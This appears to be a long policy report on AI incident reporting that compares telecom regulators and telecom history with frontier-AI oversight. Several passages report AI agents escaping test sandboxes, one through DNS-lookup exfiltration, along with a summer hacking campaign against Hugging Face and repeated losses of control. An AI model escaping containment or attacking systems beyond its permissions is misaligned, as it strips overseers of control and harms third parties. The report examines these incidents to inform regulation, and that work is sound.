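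OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and disclosed the escape in a technical report on 25 September. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was the second pause in less than three months. The first lasted two weeks and followed the attack on Hugging Face.

The table shows when each set of rules would have required a first report, assuming the rules applied and OpenAI discovered the escape on the day it happened.

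| Rules | First report due | Recipient | Did they apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC outage rules | 20 September, within two hours | FCC | No, no phone network failed |
| New York | 23 September | State regulator | No, not yet in force |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 September | AI Office | Doubtful |
| California | 5 October | Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| GSMA disclosure | No fixed date | GSMA, then affected companies | No, not a mobile technology |
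| ITU interference rules | No fixed date | The US government, from another government | No, no radio interference |

The escape probably did not count as a critical safety incident under California's rules, because it injured nobody and the published account describes a gap in network controls, not an attempt to deceive OpenAI. Even if it had counted, the reporting deadline would have fallen four days after OpenAI resumed training, so the state could have learned of the escape too late to ask whether the repair was good enough.

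New York's 72-hour deadline would have been early enough, but New York defines a reportable incident the same way California does. If a model escapes in the same way in January 2027, its developer probably won't have to report it in either state.

California might also have learned of the escape through the summaries that SB 53 requires large developers to send to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). These summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of frontier models and are normally due every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. But the escape could have appeared in one only if OpenAI had included it in such an assessment, and the next summary could have been weeks away.

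In Europe, OpenAI could have argued that a few queries to a chatbot were not a serious incident. It could also have relied on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The AI Office might have replied that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that a model on the public internet was in those conditions regardless of OpenAI's plans. If the AI Office had won on both points, OpenAI's report would have been due by the day it told the public anyway.

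The FCC's timetable would have been the most useful. A notice on 20 September could have reported that a model had reached the internet, that OpenAI had stopped it and that the cause was still unknown. A second report on 23 September could have described the DNS gap, eight days before training resumed. But a user-minute threshold would not have triggered either report, because the escape did not interrupt anyone's phone service.

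A confidential channel like the GSMA's could have alerted Anthropic and Google to check their own sandboxes before the public heard. Secrecy would have gained them little in this case, because secretly sending data out through DNS lookups is an old hacking technique. Secrecy would matter much more for a new way around several companies' safeguards. OpenAI could still have told no one, as a GSMA member can.

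The ITU procedure fits worst because it starts when a victim notices a problem and persuades its government to complain. OpenAI knew about the September escape before any outside victim complained. If the chatbot's operator had been abroad and had noticed the queries, its government could have written to the US government, which could have asked OpenAI to stop, but OpenAI had already done so.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to pause or to get permission before resuming. The company made both decisions itself. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. Its guidelines also cover how to investigate misalignment incidents.

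### What AI reporting could borrow

User-minutes work well as a threshold because even a tired engineer can calculate them without judging anyone's intentions. By contrast, the fourth category in the state laws requires a developer to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. A simpler trigger would be a model reaching any network, account or computer that its developer had barred it from using. This would have covered both the attack on Hugging Face and the September escape.

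Such a trigger would produce more reports, some of them trivial. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, according to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A regulator with a few specialists could handle eighty short notices from one company, and a pattern of small escapes in May and June might have prompted questions before the July attack.

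Arnold and Llerena also favour a wider trigger, with light reporting duties and rules that the regulator can adjust. They suggest that developers could combine and anonymise some reports, and that most incidents, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face, could have relaxed deadlines. Relaxed deadlines are reasonable for full reports. But OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, so the first notice has to come within a day or two for outsiders to have a say before training resumes. Arnold and Llerena accept that a simple notice could come first when a full report would interfere with repairs.

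Confidentiality should be easy to extend to AI incident reports, and California has already exempted its reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must also leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity when it reports to the legislature and the governor, according to the law as published by Counsel Stack. But a regulator must also be able to warn people. Some state laws limit the sharing of what developers disclose about their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena criticise these limits because the federal government may be the only authority able to act on the information.

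The practice of attributing radio interference to a state would be much harder to copy for AI. A radio transmitter has a location, and a government has usually licensed it or can find it. An AI agent might run on a rented computer in Ireland, under the control of a company in California, and attack a hospital in Kenya through a hijacked account in Brazil. Kenya would not know which government to write to until someone had read the company's logs. According to the complaint, even OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

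An ITU-style complaint also depends on a government willing to act against its own companies. The United States did not get Starlink's terminals in Iran switched off, and it might be just as slow to restrain a leading AI developer at a rival's request, though it would probably respond faster to an ally such as Australia. A system that works mainly between allies could still prevent some harm, but the ITU would add little because those governments can already contact each other directly.

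The other serious gap is the power to compel companies to cooperate. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, investigate the July attack, it restricted them to activity from the 18 days between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The FCC did not have to accept such limits when it investigated AT&T.

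California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but four months after the attack the state was still asking for a full list of incidents. On 16 November it sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company answered earlier demands with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

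An international body would have less power than California, since it could not issue subpoenas. It could maintain the common form and a list of contacts in each country, and forward urgent notices to those contacts. A national regulator would have to get the facts from the developer first, and would need a law that covers unreleased models.

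## Telecom regulators given AI duties: the United States and Germany

A national regulator can demand information from an AI developer only if a law allows it to. The United States and Germany have both given AI duties to their telecom regulators, but only Germany passed a law to do so. President Trump gave the US regulator, the FCC, its task by executive order, and lawyers dispute whether the FCC has the power to carry it out.

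### The FCC's question about state AI laws

On 30 September 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local rules that slow the building of cable networks. Most of it concerns permits and fees for digging up streets. In one paragraph, the FCC asks whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" prevent companies from providing telecom services. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the question grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

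The inquiry relies on section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to open local telephone monopolies to competition. The section bars state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecom service. States may still protect public safety and consumers if they treat competitors equally, and they may manage their own streets. If the FCC finds that a state rule violates section 253, it must pre-empt the rule, meaning that federal law overrides it.

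The FCC also believes it can declare a category of state laws inconsistent with section 253 without waiting for a company to complain about a particular one. If it did this for AI, one ruling could affect laws in dozens of states.

An inquiry only collects information, so the FCC would have to take further steps before it could override anything. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) supported faster construction but argued that states can be useful places to test rules for new technologies.

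### What the executive order added

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. Section 6 directs the FCC's chair to open a proceeding to consider a national standard for what developers must report and disclose about their AI models. If adopted, the standard would override conflicting state laws.

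Setting a disclosure standard for AI models would be a much larger task than the September inquiry, which was about phone and cable companies. The standard would apply to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which the FCC does not normally regulate, and could displace parts of the incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. For example, if the FCC required developers to report within 30 days, it might treat New York's 72-hour deadline as a conflict. The FCC could also set a stricter standard than the states and give the federal government a single place to receive reports, but the order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

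The order does not call for the FCC to test models. Even if section 6 were fully carried out, the agency would receive documents from developers but would need some other authority to check them against the models.

A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that this order instead instructs officials to look for ways to do so. The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain when its own rules override state AI laws.

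Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects a different part of the order to have the most effect. It directs the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband subsidies from states with "onerous" AI laws. More than $21 billion could be at stake across the country. A poor rural state might drop an AI bill to keep its share, whereas California could afford to lose its share.

A draft of the order, leaked in November 2025, criticised California's SB 53 by name. The final version does not, but Bullock still thought SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would probably become targets.

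### The telecom industry's argument

INCOMPAS (2025), an association of smaller and newer telecom companies, made one of the fullest arguments for pre-emption. Its members use AI to detect scam calls, route traffic and predict equipment failures. It argued that a state law restricting these uses could have the effect of prohibiting a telecom service, even if no state official intended that.

A state might require companies to complete an impact assessment each time they change an AI system that affects consumers. A phone company might need to update its scam filter every day as scammers change their methods, so the assessments would leave the filter permanently out of date. Under a test that the FCC adopted in a 1997 case about payphones, a rule breaks section 253 if it "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete, even if it doesn't shut the service down. In 2020, a federal appeals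 court upheld most of an FCC order that applied this test to small mobile antennas.

The US Chamber of Commerce also supported the FCC's effort to find and remove barriers to broadband, in comments by Crenshaw (2025).

The scam filter is a reasonable case for section 253, but it is very different from a frontier model. INCOMPAS complains that SB 53 selects developers by their revenue and computing power instead of by what their models can do. But requiring OpenAI to report an escaped agent seems unlikely to stop anyone from offering phone service. INCOMPAS itself says its proposal "does not regulate AI models writ large" and accepts that states could keep regulating AI in other contexts. If the FCC decides that its powers are too narrow, INCOMPAS wants it to ask Congress for more.

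### The states' reply

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah as well as many Democrats, answered in December 2025. Their filing, *Reply Comments of the States* (Weiser, Mayes, Bonta and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI falls on the wrong side of a distinction in the Communications Act.

The Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content, as a phone call does. An "information service" offers a way of generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information through telecommunications, which describes a chatbot well. The FCC has little power to regulate information services. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC cannot pre-empt state law where it lacks the authority to regulate.

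This argument is strong against a disclosure standard for AI models but weaker against the industry's example of a scam filter. Section 253 protects telecom services from state requirements of any kind, even on subjects the FCC does not regulate. For instance, the FCC does not manage city streets, but it has limited what cities may charge for putting antennas on them. A state AI law that actually disabled scam filters could be challenged on the same grounds, whether or not AI is an information service.

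Weiser and his fellow attorneys general also argue that the FCC would need evidence in such cases. Courts have required an actual or effective prohibition, not just the possibility of one. The FCC's question does not define AI, name a state law or describe any harm to a phone service. The attorneys general add that the FCC's theory would let it stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations. That example is a stretch, since disciplining a lawyer would not obstruct anyone's telecom service, but it shows how broadly the question is worded.

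Others had doubts before the states replied. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, found that the FCC's authority over communications services is "not boundless" and depends on whether it has jurisdiction over the particular service.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects to the whole strategy. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC has made the same objection to the FTC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

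### What recent court rulings imply

Until 2024, federal courts usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what section 253 means. The 2020 ruling on antennas relied partly on the old practice. INCOMPAS believes the plain words of the statute lead to the same result. That may be right for antennas, but saying that the plain words cover AI is a bigger step.

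In June 2025 the Supreme Court also decided, in a case about unwanted faxes, that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of a law in later lawsuits. An FCC declaration that a category of AI laws was invalid might therefore not settle much, because a company that relied on it could still face a judge who disagreed.

The Supreme Court expects federal agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The attorneys general cite a 2022 case in which it blocked a federal rule requiring vaccination or testing at large workplaces. The Court could well treat national disclosure rules for AI developers the same way, and Congress wrote section 253 when few Americans had internet access.

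The FCC's opponents can also point to its net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic over the rest. An appeals court struck down the rules in January 2025, and remarked that everyone agreed that "edge providers", such as Netflix and Google's search engine, offer information services. A chatbot looks much like an edge provider. Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chair, had opposed the rules as an overreach, so he would have to explain why the FCC has more power over a chatbot than over a broadband company.

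A more important limit for frontier AI is that Section 253 allows the FCC to remove state requirements but does not obviously allow it to create new ones for companies outside telecom. To make developers file reports, the FCC would probably have to use its "ancillary" authority, which covers steps needed to carry out its other duties. Courts have kept this authority narrow. In 2005, a court struck down an FCC rule on copy protection in digital televisions because the rule governed what the sets did after the broadcast had arrived. The same reasoning could apply to AI models, which do nearly all of their work before or after any transmission.

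The FCC might therefore win a case about a state law that crippled a phone network's scam filter, but a general disclosure standard for AI models would probably not survive unless Congress passed a law to support it.

### No proceeding a year later

Carr announced the day after the order that the FCC would open the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have done so.

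The order's timetable offers one explanation. The FCC's deadline depends on another department, as the table shows.

| Step in the order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department publishes a list of onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| FCC opens its proceeding | 90 days after the list appears, so 9 June 2026 at the latest if the list was on time |
| FCC decides whether to adopt a standard | None |

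Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's federal moves against state AI laws, published on 29 November 2026, includes neither a Commerce Department list nor an FCC proceeding. Without the list, the FCC's 90-day period would not have started. But the order did not bar Carr from starting early, and he had said he would act. He may have had doubts about the FCC's authority, or the White House may have preferred to wait for Congress. Neither has publicly explained the delay.

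The FCC has been much bolder about telephone lines, which are squarely within its traditional work. In the paragraph of its 2025 inquiry that raised AI, it also asked about states that make companies keep providing old-fashioned phone service. *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was circulating a draft order to override California's rules on retiring copper lines, as AT&T had requested.

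Other parts of the order have moved further. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which it would pursue AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers (Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). In the statement, the FTC also claims that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with this policy. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled.

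The threat of pre-emption has not stopped states from passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that they were increasingly doing so six months after the order. Illinois added its frontier law in July. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing about federal pre-emption at a Washington conference in December. The question now moves to Congress, where the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act.

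### Why Germany chose its network regulator

The EU's AI Act left each member state to decide by 2 August 2025 which authorities would enforce most of its rules. Germany missed that deadline by almost a year. The Bundestag, its lower house of parliament, scheduled the vote on the government's bill for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The resulting law, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July.

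Germany gives the central role in implementing the EU AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms, radio spectrum, energy networks, post and railways. The agency took up the work at once, as it announced in *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026).

The main rivals for the job were the data protection authorities, which had asked for it in 2024. They know how automated decisions can harm people, but Germany has a federal authority and one for each of its 16 states, and companies feared that they would interpret the Act in different ways. The states also carry out most product inspections. The Bundesnetzagentur was a convenient exception because it is a federal agency that already inspected radio equipment and electronics throughout the country. Since 2024 it has also coordinated the enforcement of EU rules for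 online platforms in Germany.

In its statement *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the decision to bring supervision together in one agency. Its members have a commercial interest, since they hope to assess AI systems under the Act and would find one authority easier to deal with than many.

### What the Bundesnetzagentur supervises

As Germany's main market surveillance authority for AI, the agency checks whether systems on sale or in use comply with the Act, and can order a company to correct or withdraw one that does not. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* adds that it is the central body for complaints about violations. According to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*, it must also promote innovation. Enforcing the Act and promoting innovation can conflict, because the agency may later investigate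 a company that asked it for advice.

It shares the work with several other authorities. The table follows the AI Act and the government's plans for the German law.

| Subject | Main supervisor |
|---|---|
| Most AI systems on the German market | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in banking and insurance | BaFin, the financial regulator |
| AI in products such as medical devices | The authorities that already inspect those products |
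| Personal data used by an AI system | Federal and state data protection authorities |
| General-purpose models, including frontier models | The EU's AI Office |

The last row means the German agency does not supervise frontier models as such. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission has also been able to fine developers since August 2026.

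The two levels still have to work together. Suppose a Berlin company builds a tool for selecting job applicants on top of an American model, and the tool unfairly rejects older people. The Bundesnetzagentur can examine the tool and the company's records, but if the cause lies in the model, it may need information that only the American developer has. It can then ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. That is adequate for an investigation into unfair hiring, but far too slow if a model is helping someone break into hospital computer systems.

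Much of the agency's own work has not started either. The rules for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will not apply until December 2027. Providers of these systems will then have to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the agency should become one of Europe's larger recipients of AI incident reports. Until then it mainly enforces the Act's bans, such as the ban on scoring people by their social behaviour, and duties such as telling users they are talking to a machine.

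### Staff and early results

The Bundesnetzagentur employs around 3,000 people across all its fields, but few of them were hired to assess AI. The testing companies' association called for a rapid build-up of capable market supervision, which suggests it did not think the agency was ready in July 2026. The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data and fundamental rights.

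In July 2025, a year before it gained its powers, the German regulator opened a help desk to explain the Act to companies, especially small ones. That work helps prepare it to answer complaints, but not to measure what a model can do.

Four months is too short a time to judge its enforcement. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an autumn 2026 article on a data protection blog, argues that the data protection authorities usually matter more to companies that use AI. They can already act whenever a system processes personal data, under a law that has applied since 2018. The blog's publisher sells data protection advice, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the delay to the high-risk rules makes the argument plausible for now.

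### Other countries with the same idea

Lithuania and Slovenia also gave their communications regulators a leading role in supervising AI systems. Finland divided the work among existing authorities and made its transport and communications agency the point of contact. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, which also oversees radio spectrum, proposed in 2024 to coordinate supervision together. They wanted inspectors who already checked a product, such as a toy or a lift, to check the AI inside it too.

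Countries chose telecom regulators for similar reasons. Much of the AI Act is product safety law, and these agencies already know how to find an unsafe product, test it or have it tested, and take it off the market. A small country can also avoid the cost of a new agency. Spain created a new agency, so telecom regulators were a common choice but not the only practical one.

None of these governments chose its telecom regulator for expertise in evaluating frontier models. EU governments did not need to, because the AI Act gives that job to the AI Office.

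### What a telecom regulator brings and what it lacks

Regulators like the Bundesnetzagentur are good at getting illegal devices out of shops. In 2017 the agency banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that sent children's speech over the internet and had an unsecured Bluetooth connection that strangers nearby could use to listen in. It treated the doll as an illegal hidden listening device, had it removed from German shops and told parents to destroy it. The manufacturer being abroad hardly mattered, because the agency could act against the shops.

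The agency's staff know how to handle complaints, buy samples without warning the seller, preserve evidence and write orders that will stand up in court. These skills would also help with many AI products, and a new AI institute would take years to learn them. The FCC has similar experience with radio equipment and phone outages.

Neither agency has much experience drawing out a model's hidden abilities, so both would have to borrow specialists from an AI security institute or pay outside evaluators.

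Most leading Western AI developers are in the United States, where the FCC could send investigators to their offices if Congress gave it the power. Germany's agency has clear legal powers, but most of the developers and their engineers are beyond its reach. The AI Act partly deals with this by applying to foreign companies that sell in the EU and requiring many of them to appoint a representative there. A German order could then keep a chatbot off the German market.

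German inspectors cannot threaten to withdraw a model from the market if nobody is selling it. When OpenAI's agent escaped from a test in September 2026, there was no product for them to withdraw. A US regulator was best placed to ask questions about the escape, but no federal law had directed the FCC to do so.

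## How telecom bodies dealt with the internet

Telecom institutions have faced a fast-moving technology from outside their field before. The internet began as a US research project, and over four decades the ITU, ISO or some of their members tried to replace its protocols, build a world centre for its security, extend a treaty to cover it, and redesign it.

### OSI against TCP/IP

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data because each company had its own protocols, the rules machines follow to communicate. In 1977 ISO set up a committee to write protocols that any manufacturer could use, a project called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes OSI as a plan for a comprehensive set of standards, led by people from the computer industry. The CCITT, the committee that wrote the ITU's telephone standards until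 1993, joined the project. Many of its members represented state telephone monopolies, which expected to carry the data traffic.

The internet's own protocols, TCP/IP, were further along than OSI. Two American researchers, Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, worked out the basic design in 1973, and the US military's research network switched to it in January 1983. OSI's general model, which divides a network's work into seven layers, became a standard in 1984, and many of the protocols for those layers came later.

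Governments backed OSI anyway. Almost all of them opposed the internet as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). Even the United States planned to move to OSI, and from August 1990 federal agencies had to specify it when they bought new networks. Many bought equipment that could run OSI but kept using TCP/IP, because everyone they wanted to reach used it. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

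OSI failed partly because its committee never settled a disagreement over how to send data. The telephone companies wanted the network to set up a path before any data moved, as it does for a phone call, and to ensure delivery. Many computer engineers wanted to send each packet separately and let the computers at either end check that everything had arrived. The committee put both methods into the standard, along with five classes of the protocol that manages delivery, so two companies could follow OSI and still sell incompatible products. Similarly, two laboratories could follow SC 42's planned specification on testing generative AI and produce results that can't be compared.

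The two camps also worked in a different order.

| | OSI | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Agree the full specification, then build | Build and try it, then standardise |
| Who took part | Mostly delegates of national bodies and telephone administrations | Anyone who joined the mailing list |
| Text of the standards | For sale | Free |
| Software | Late and often expensive | Free with a version of Unix that universities used |
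| Evidence that a standard worked | Votes, with tests afterwards | Independent programs that could communicate |
| Typical failure | Options that nobody had tried together | Flaws that millions of users already depended on |

Engineers who were there still disagree about how much the standards process mattered. In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell, Chiappa (2013) considers Russell's history accurate but too focused on that process. Chiappa gives more weight to TCP/IP's existing users, because a network is worth more to each user when more people are on it. If Chiappa is right, OSI might have lost to TCP/IP even with a better committee.

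OSI's technical work also had some value. In 1992 the internet was running short of addresses, and its own architecture board chose an OSI protocol as the replacement for the existing one. The engineers rebelled and the board backed down. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, from the same discussion, disputes Russell's account of this episode. Crocker was on the group that steered the internet's standards at the time, and believes that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning on its merits and that people were angry because the board chose before the community had finished its evaluation. The engineers then designed their own replacement, IPv6, and published it in 1995. Three decades later about half of Google's users have it, so writing working code first does not guarantee fast adoption.

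Some products of the joint ISO and CCITT work did last. Browsers still use its certificate format, X.509, to check that a website is genuine. A common form for AI incident reports would be much like a certificate format, which is small and well defined and has to be read by many competing programs.

If AI evaluation followed the rule of working code first, several laboratories would run a test on real models and compare results before anyone sent its text to SC 42. ISO's rules allow this, since trial periods do not count towards the time limit. The same rule is riskier for releasing models. The early internet's designers left out most protection against abuse, and its users have lived with spam and forged addresses ever since. A government that wants to test models before release is trying to find the flaws before users are exposed to them.

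### ITU-IMPACT

Malaysia proposed an international centre against cyberthreats in 2006 and provided most of its startup funding, including a $13 million grant. The centre, named the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), opened its headquarters in Cyberjaya, near Kuala Lumpur, in March 2009. The ITU had no operations centre of its own, so it made IMPACT the home of its cybersecurity programme and later named it the ITU's cybersecurity "executing arm".

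IMPACT's main promise was a Global Response Centre that would detect threats early, warn every member and give experts in different countries a secure place to respond to attacks together. More than 140 countries joined, though the United States did not. For many smaller countries, IMPACT was the first substantial offer of international help with cybersecurity.

IMPACT mostly gave countries training. It ran courses and exercises, assessed whether countries were ready to have a national response team, and helped some of them set one up. Its warnings relied heavily on data from security companies such as Kaspersky and Symantec, which also sold warnings directly to customers.

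Its best-known emergency was Flame, a spying program that Kaspersky found in 2012 after the ITU asked it to investigate attacks in the Middle East. The ITU's warning to its members was useful, but Iran's national response team and a university laboratory in Budapest were already studying the program. The *Washington Post* later reported that the United States and Israel had built it. An incident centre that belongs to governments will sometimes have to warn members about an operation by other members, and an AI centre would face the same problem if one state used a model to attack another.

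Other organizations handled the day-to-day work on serious attacks. After a worm disabled thousands of computers in November 1988, the US government funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Other teams followed, and in 1990 they formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams. Existing members must vouch for each applicant. Teams share sensitive warnings because they know who will receive them, and it is hard to reproduce that familiarity by signing up 140 governments.

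The response to the Conficker worm shows what such informal networks can do. By 2009 the worm had infected millions of computers, and one version could look for instructions at any of 50,000 new web addresses a day. Security companies, researchers and ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, formed a working group to block those addresses in advance, which required help from the managers of more than 100 countries' domains. The group largely kept the worm's creators from using the infected computers, but it could not make the owners remove the worm.

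IMPACT's partnership with the ITU had faded by the late 2010s. Little public information exists about why it ended, so any explanation is partly a guess. IMPACT depended on one host government and on companies that did not need it, and the skilled teams it most wanted to connect were already in contact. The ITU continued the training and exercises, which suggests these were the services its members valued.

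However, FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Chinese and American developers may both need to be warned about a new way to bypass their models' safeguards, and a network that depends on trust could lose one side when relations are worst. An ITU contact list would be slower and less expert, but removing a government from it would be hard.

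### The treaty conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a separate treaty from the one on radio, contain general principles for how operators in different countries connect their services and pay each other. Governments agreed to them in 1988, when international traffic was mostly phone calls between monopolies. By 2012 much of that traffic had moved to the internet, along with its revenue, and the ITU called the World Conference on International Telecommunications in Dubai to update the treaty.

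Governments and companies wanted different things. European phone companies had campaigned for a rule that would make the senders of internet traffic, such as Google, pay for its delivery. Some African and Arab governments wanted help against fraud and spam. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several others drafted text that would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They withdrew the draft within days, after it leaked.

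The ITU's Secretary-General had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. Late on 12 December, the chair asked delegates to hold up their placards so that he could sense the mood on a non-binding resolution about the ITU's role in the internet. He then declared it adopted. Spain asked whether that had been a vote, and he said it had not.

The following evening Iran demanded a formal vote on an African proposal for the preamble, which recognised member states' right of access to international telecom services. Opponents objected to giving governments a right in a passage about human rights. The proposal passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions. The United States announced that it would not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others soon followed.

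Eighty-nine countries signed, according to Converge Digest's *World Conference on Telecommunications Ends without Support from Major Players*. Another 55 eligible countries did not sign in Dubai. They included Japan and most of Europe, but also India and Kenya, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries or between democracies and the rest.

The treaty was milder than the dispute over it suggests. Its articles never mention the internet and expressly exclude content. Critics feared that new articles on security and unwanted bulk messages would give censors an excuse, and the nonbinding resolution on the internet looked to them like a first step. They objected mostly to where the treaty might lead and to how the chair had reached the outcome.

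The 1988 and 2012 versions of the treaty have both been in force since 2015, and which one applies depends on the countries involved. It is hard to show that this has done much damage. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that members who surveyed operators in one region found none that used the treaty, while members from another region found operators that cite it in contracts.

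### The dispute returns in Doha

Three expert groups have reviewed the treaty since 2016. In 2022, governments used ITU's *Resolution 146* to continue the reviews and ask the latest group to report in time for the Doha conference. The group could not agree on what to do next, or even on whether it was allowed to examine the treaty provision by provision. Its report lists four options: stop the discussion, pause it until there is consensus, appoint another group, or call a new treaty conference.

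The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a bloc of former Soviet states, wants the new conference. According to the RCC, the Russian operators MegaFon and Rostelecom made submissions alongside the bloc at the expert group's last meeting in January 2026. In its statement to the group, the RCC argues that countries with no interest in the treaty should not prevent others from improving it, and complains that richer countries negotiate technology treaties in groups that developing countries cannot join. A new version would not bind countries that preferred the 1988 one, which the RCC presents as an advantage. But a treaty that its opponents can ignore would be of little use for frontier AI, because two countries host most of the developers.

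Some members already want a revised treaty to cover AI. The most specific text comes from Hill, the member that also submitted the call for AI red lines. It would have governments ensure that AI systems do not have full autonomous control of critical parts of the international network, and that the builders of AI used in the network are accountable for what the AI produces. Other members replied that a treaty is too inflexible for technology that changes this quickly.

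African countries filed an amendment to Resolution 146 two days before the Doha conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have reopened negotiations or ended the review. The Internet Society opposed a new conference in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) because it could revive the 2012 split. CircleID noted that the ITU's closing announcement does not explain what governments decided.

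### New IP

In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese mobile operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's standardisation sector to begin work on "New IP", a redesign of the internet's core protocols. They argued that the existing protocols don't guarantee data delivery, which makes them inadequate for remote surgery or holographic calls. They also wanted stronger built-in security and better links between different kinds of network, such as satellite and factory networks.

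The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group that maintains the internet's protocols, replied in March 2020. It saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs, and pointed to work already under way, for example on guaranteed delivery times. It considered it harmful to replace the protocols wholesale with a top-down design. The *Financial Times* reported fears that the design would let a network operator cut off individual users. Huawei answered that its purpose was purely technical, and the published papers were too vague to show which side was right.

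Much of the argument was about where protocols should be developed. The Internet Society maintains that the best place is the IETF, where anyone can take part without a fee and companies adopt the results voluntarily. In the ITU, governments have the final say, and some developing countries write its Recommendations into national law, so a design might spread even if engineers were not persuaded by it.

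This objection is fair, but it slightly overstates the IETF's merits. Most of the IETF's active participants work for large companies, and few come from poor countries. Huawei was one of its biggest contributors and could have taken New IP there, but it may have had innocent reasons for choosing the ITU. The ITU had run a group on the networks of 2030 since 2018, chaired by a Huawei engineer, and the phone companies that attend the ITU have always been more interested in guaranteed service than internet engineers are.

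European governments, the United States and many internet organisations opposed the proposal, and the ITU's study groups did not agree to take it up. Similar ideas returned under other names but were no longer presented as replacements for the internet's core. The Internet Society still listed "alternative network models" among its concerns for Doha.

### Four failures as predictions for AI

OSI is most often criticized for arriving late. Its committee began work before most of the world had heard of TCP/IP, but took too long to produce anything usable. SC 42 also started early, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, yet its specification on testing generative AI may appear ten years after the committee began. The prediction of lateness therefore looks right for test methods. Lateness may matter less here, because evaluators are not as committed to any single method as users were to TCP/IP,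 and a good standard published in 2028 could still be widely adopted. The bodies are not especially late for incident reports, since the first state laws are less than a year old and the formats are not yet settled.

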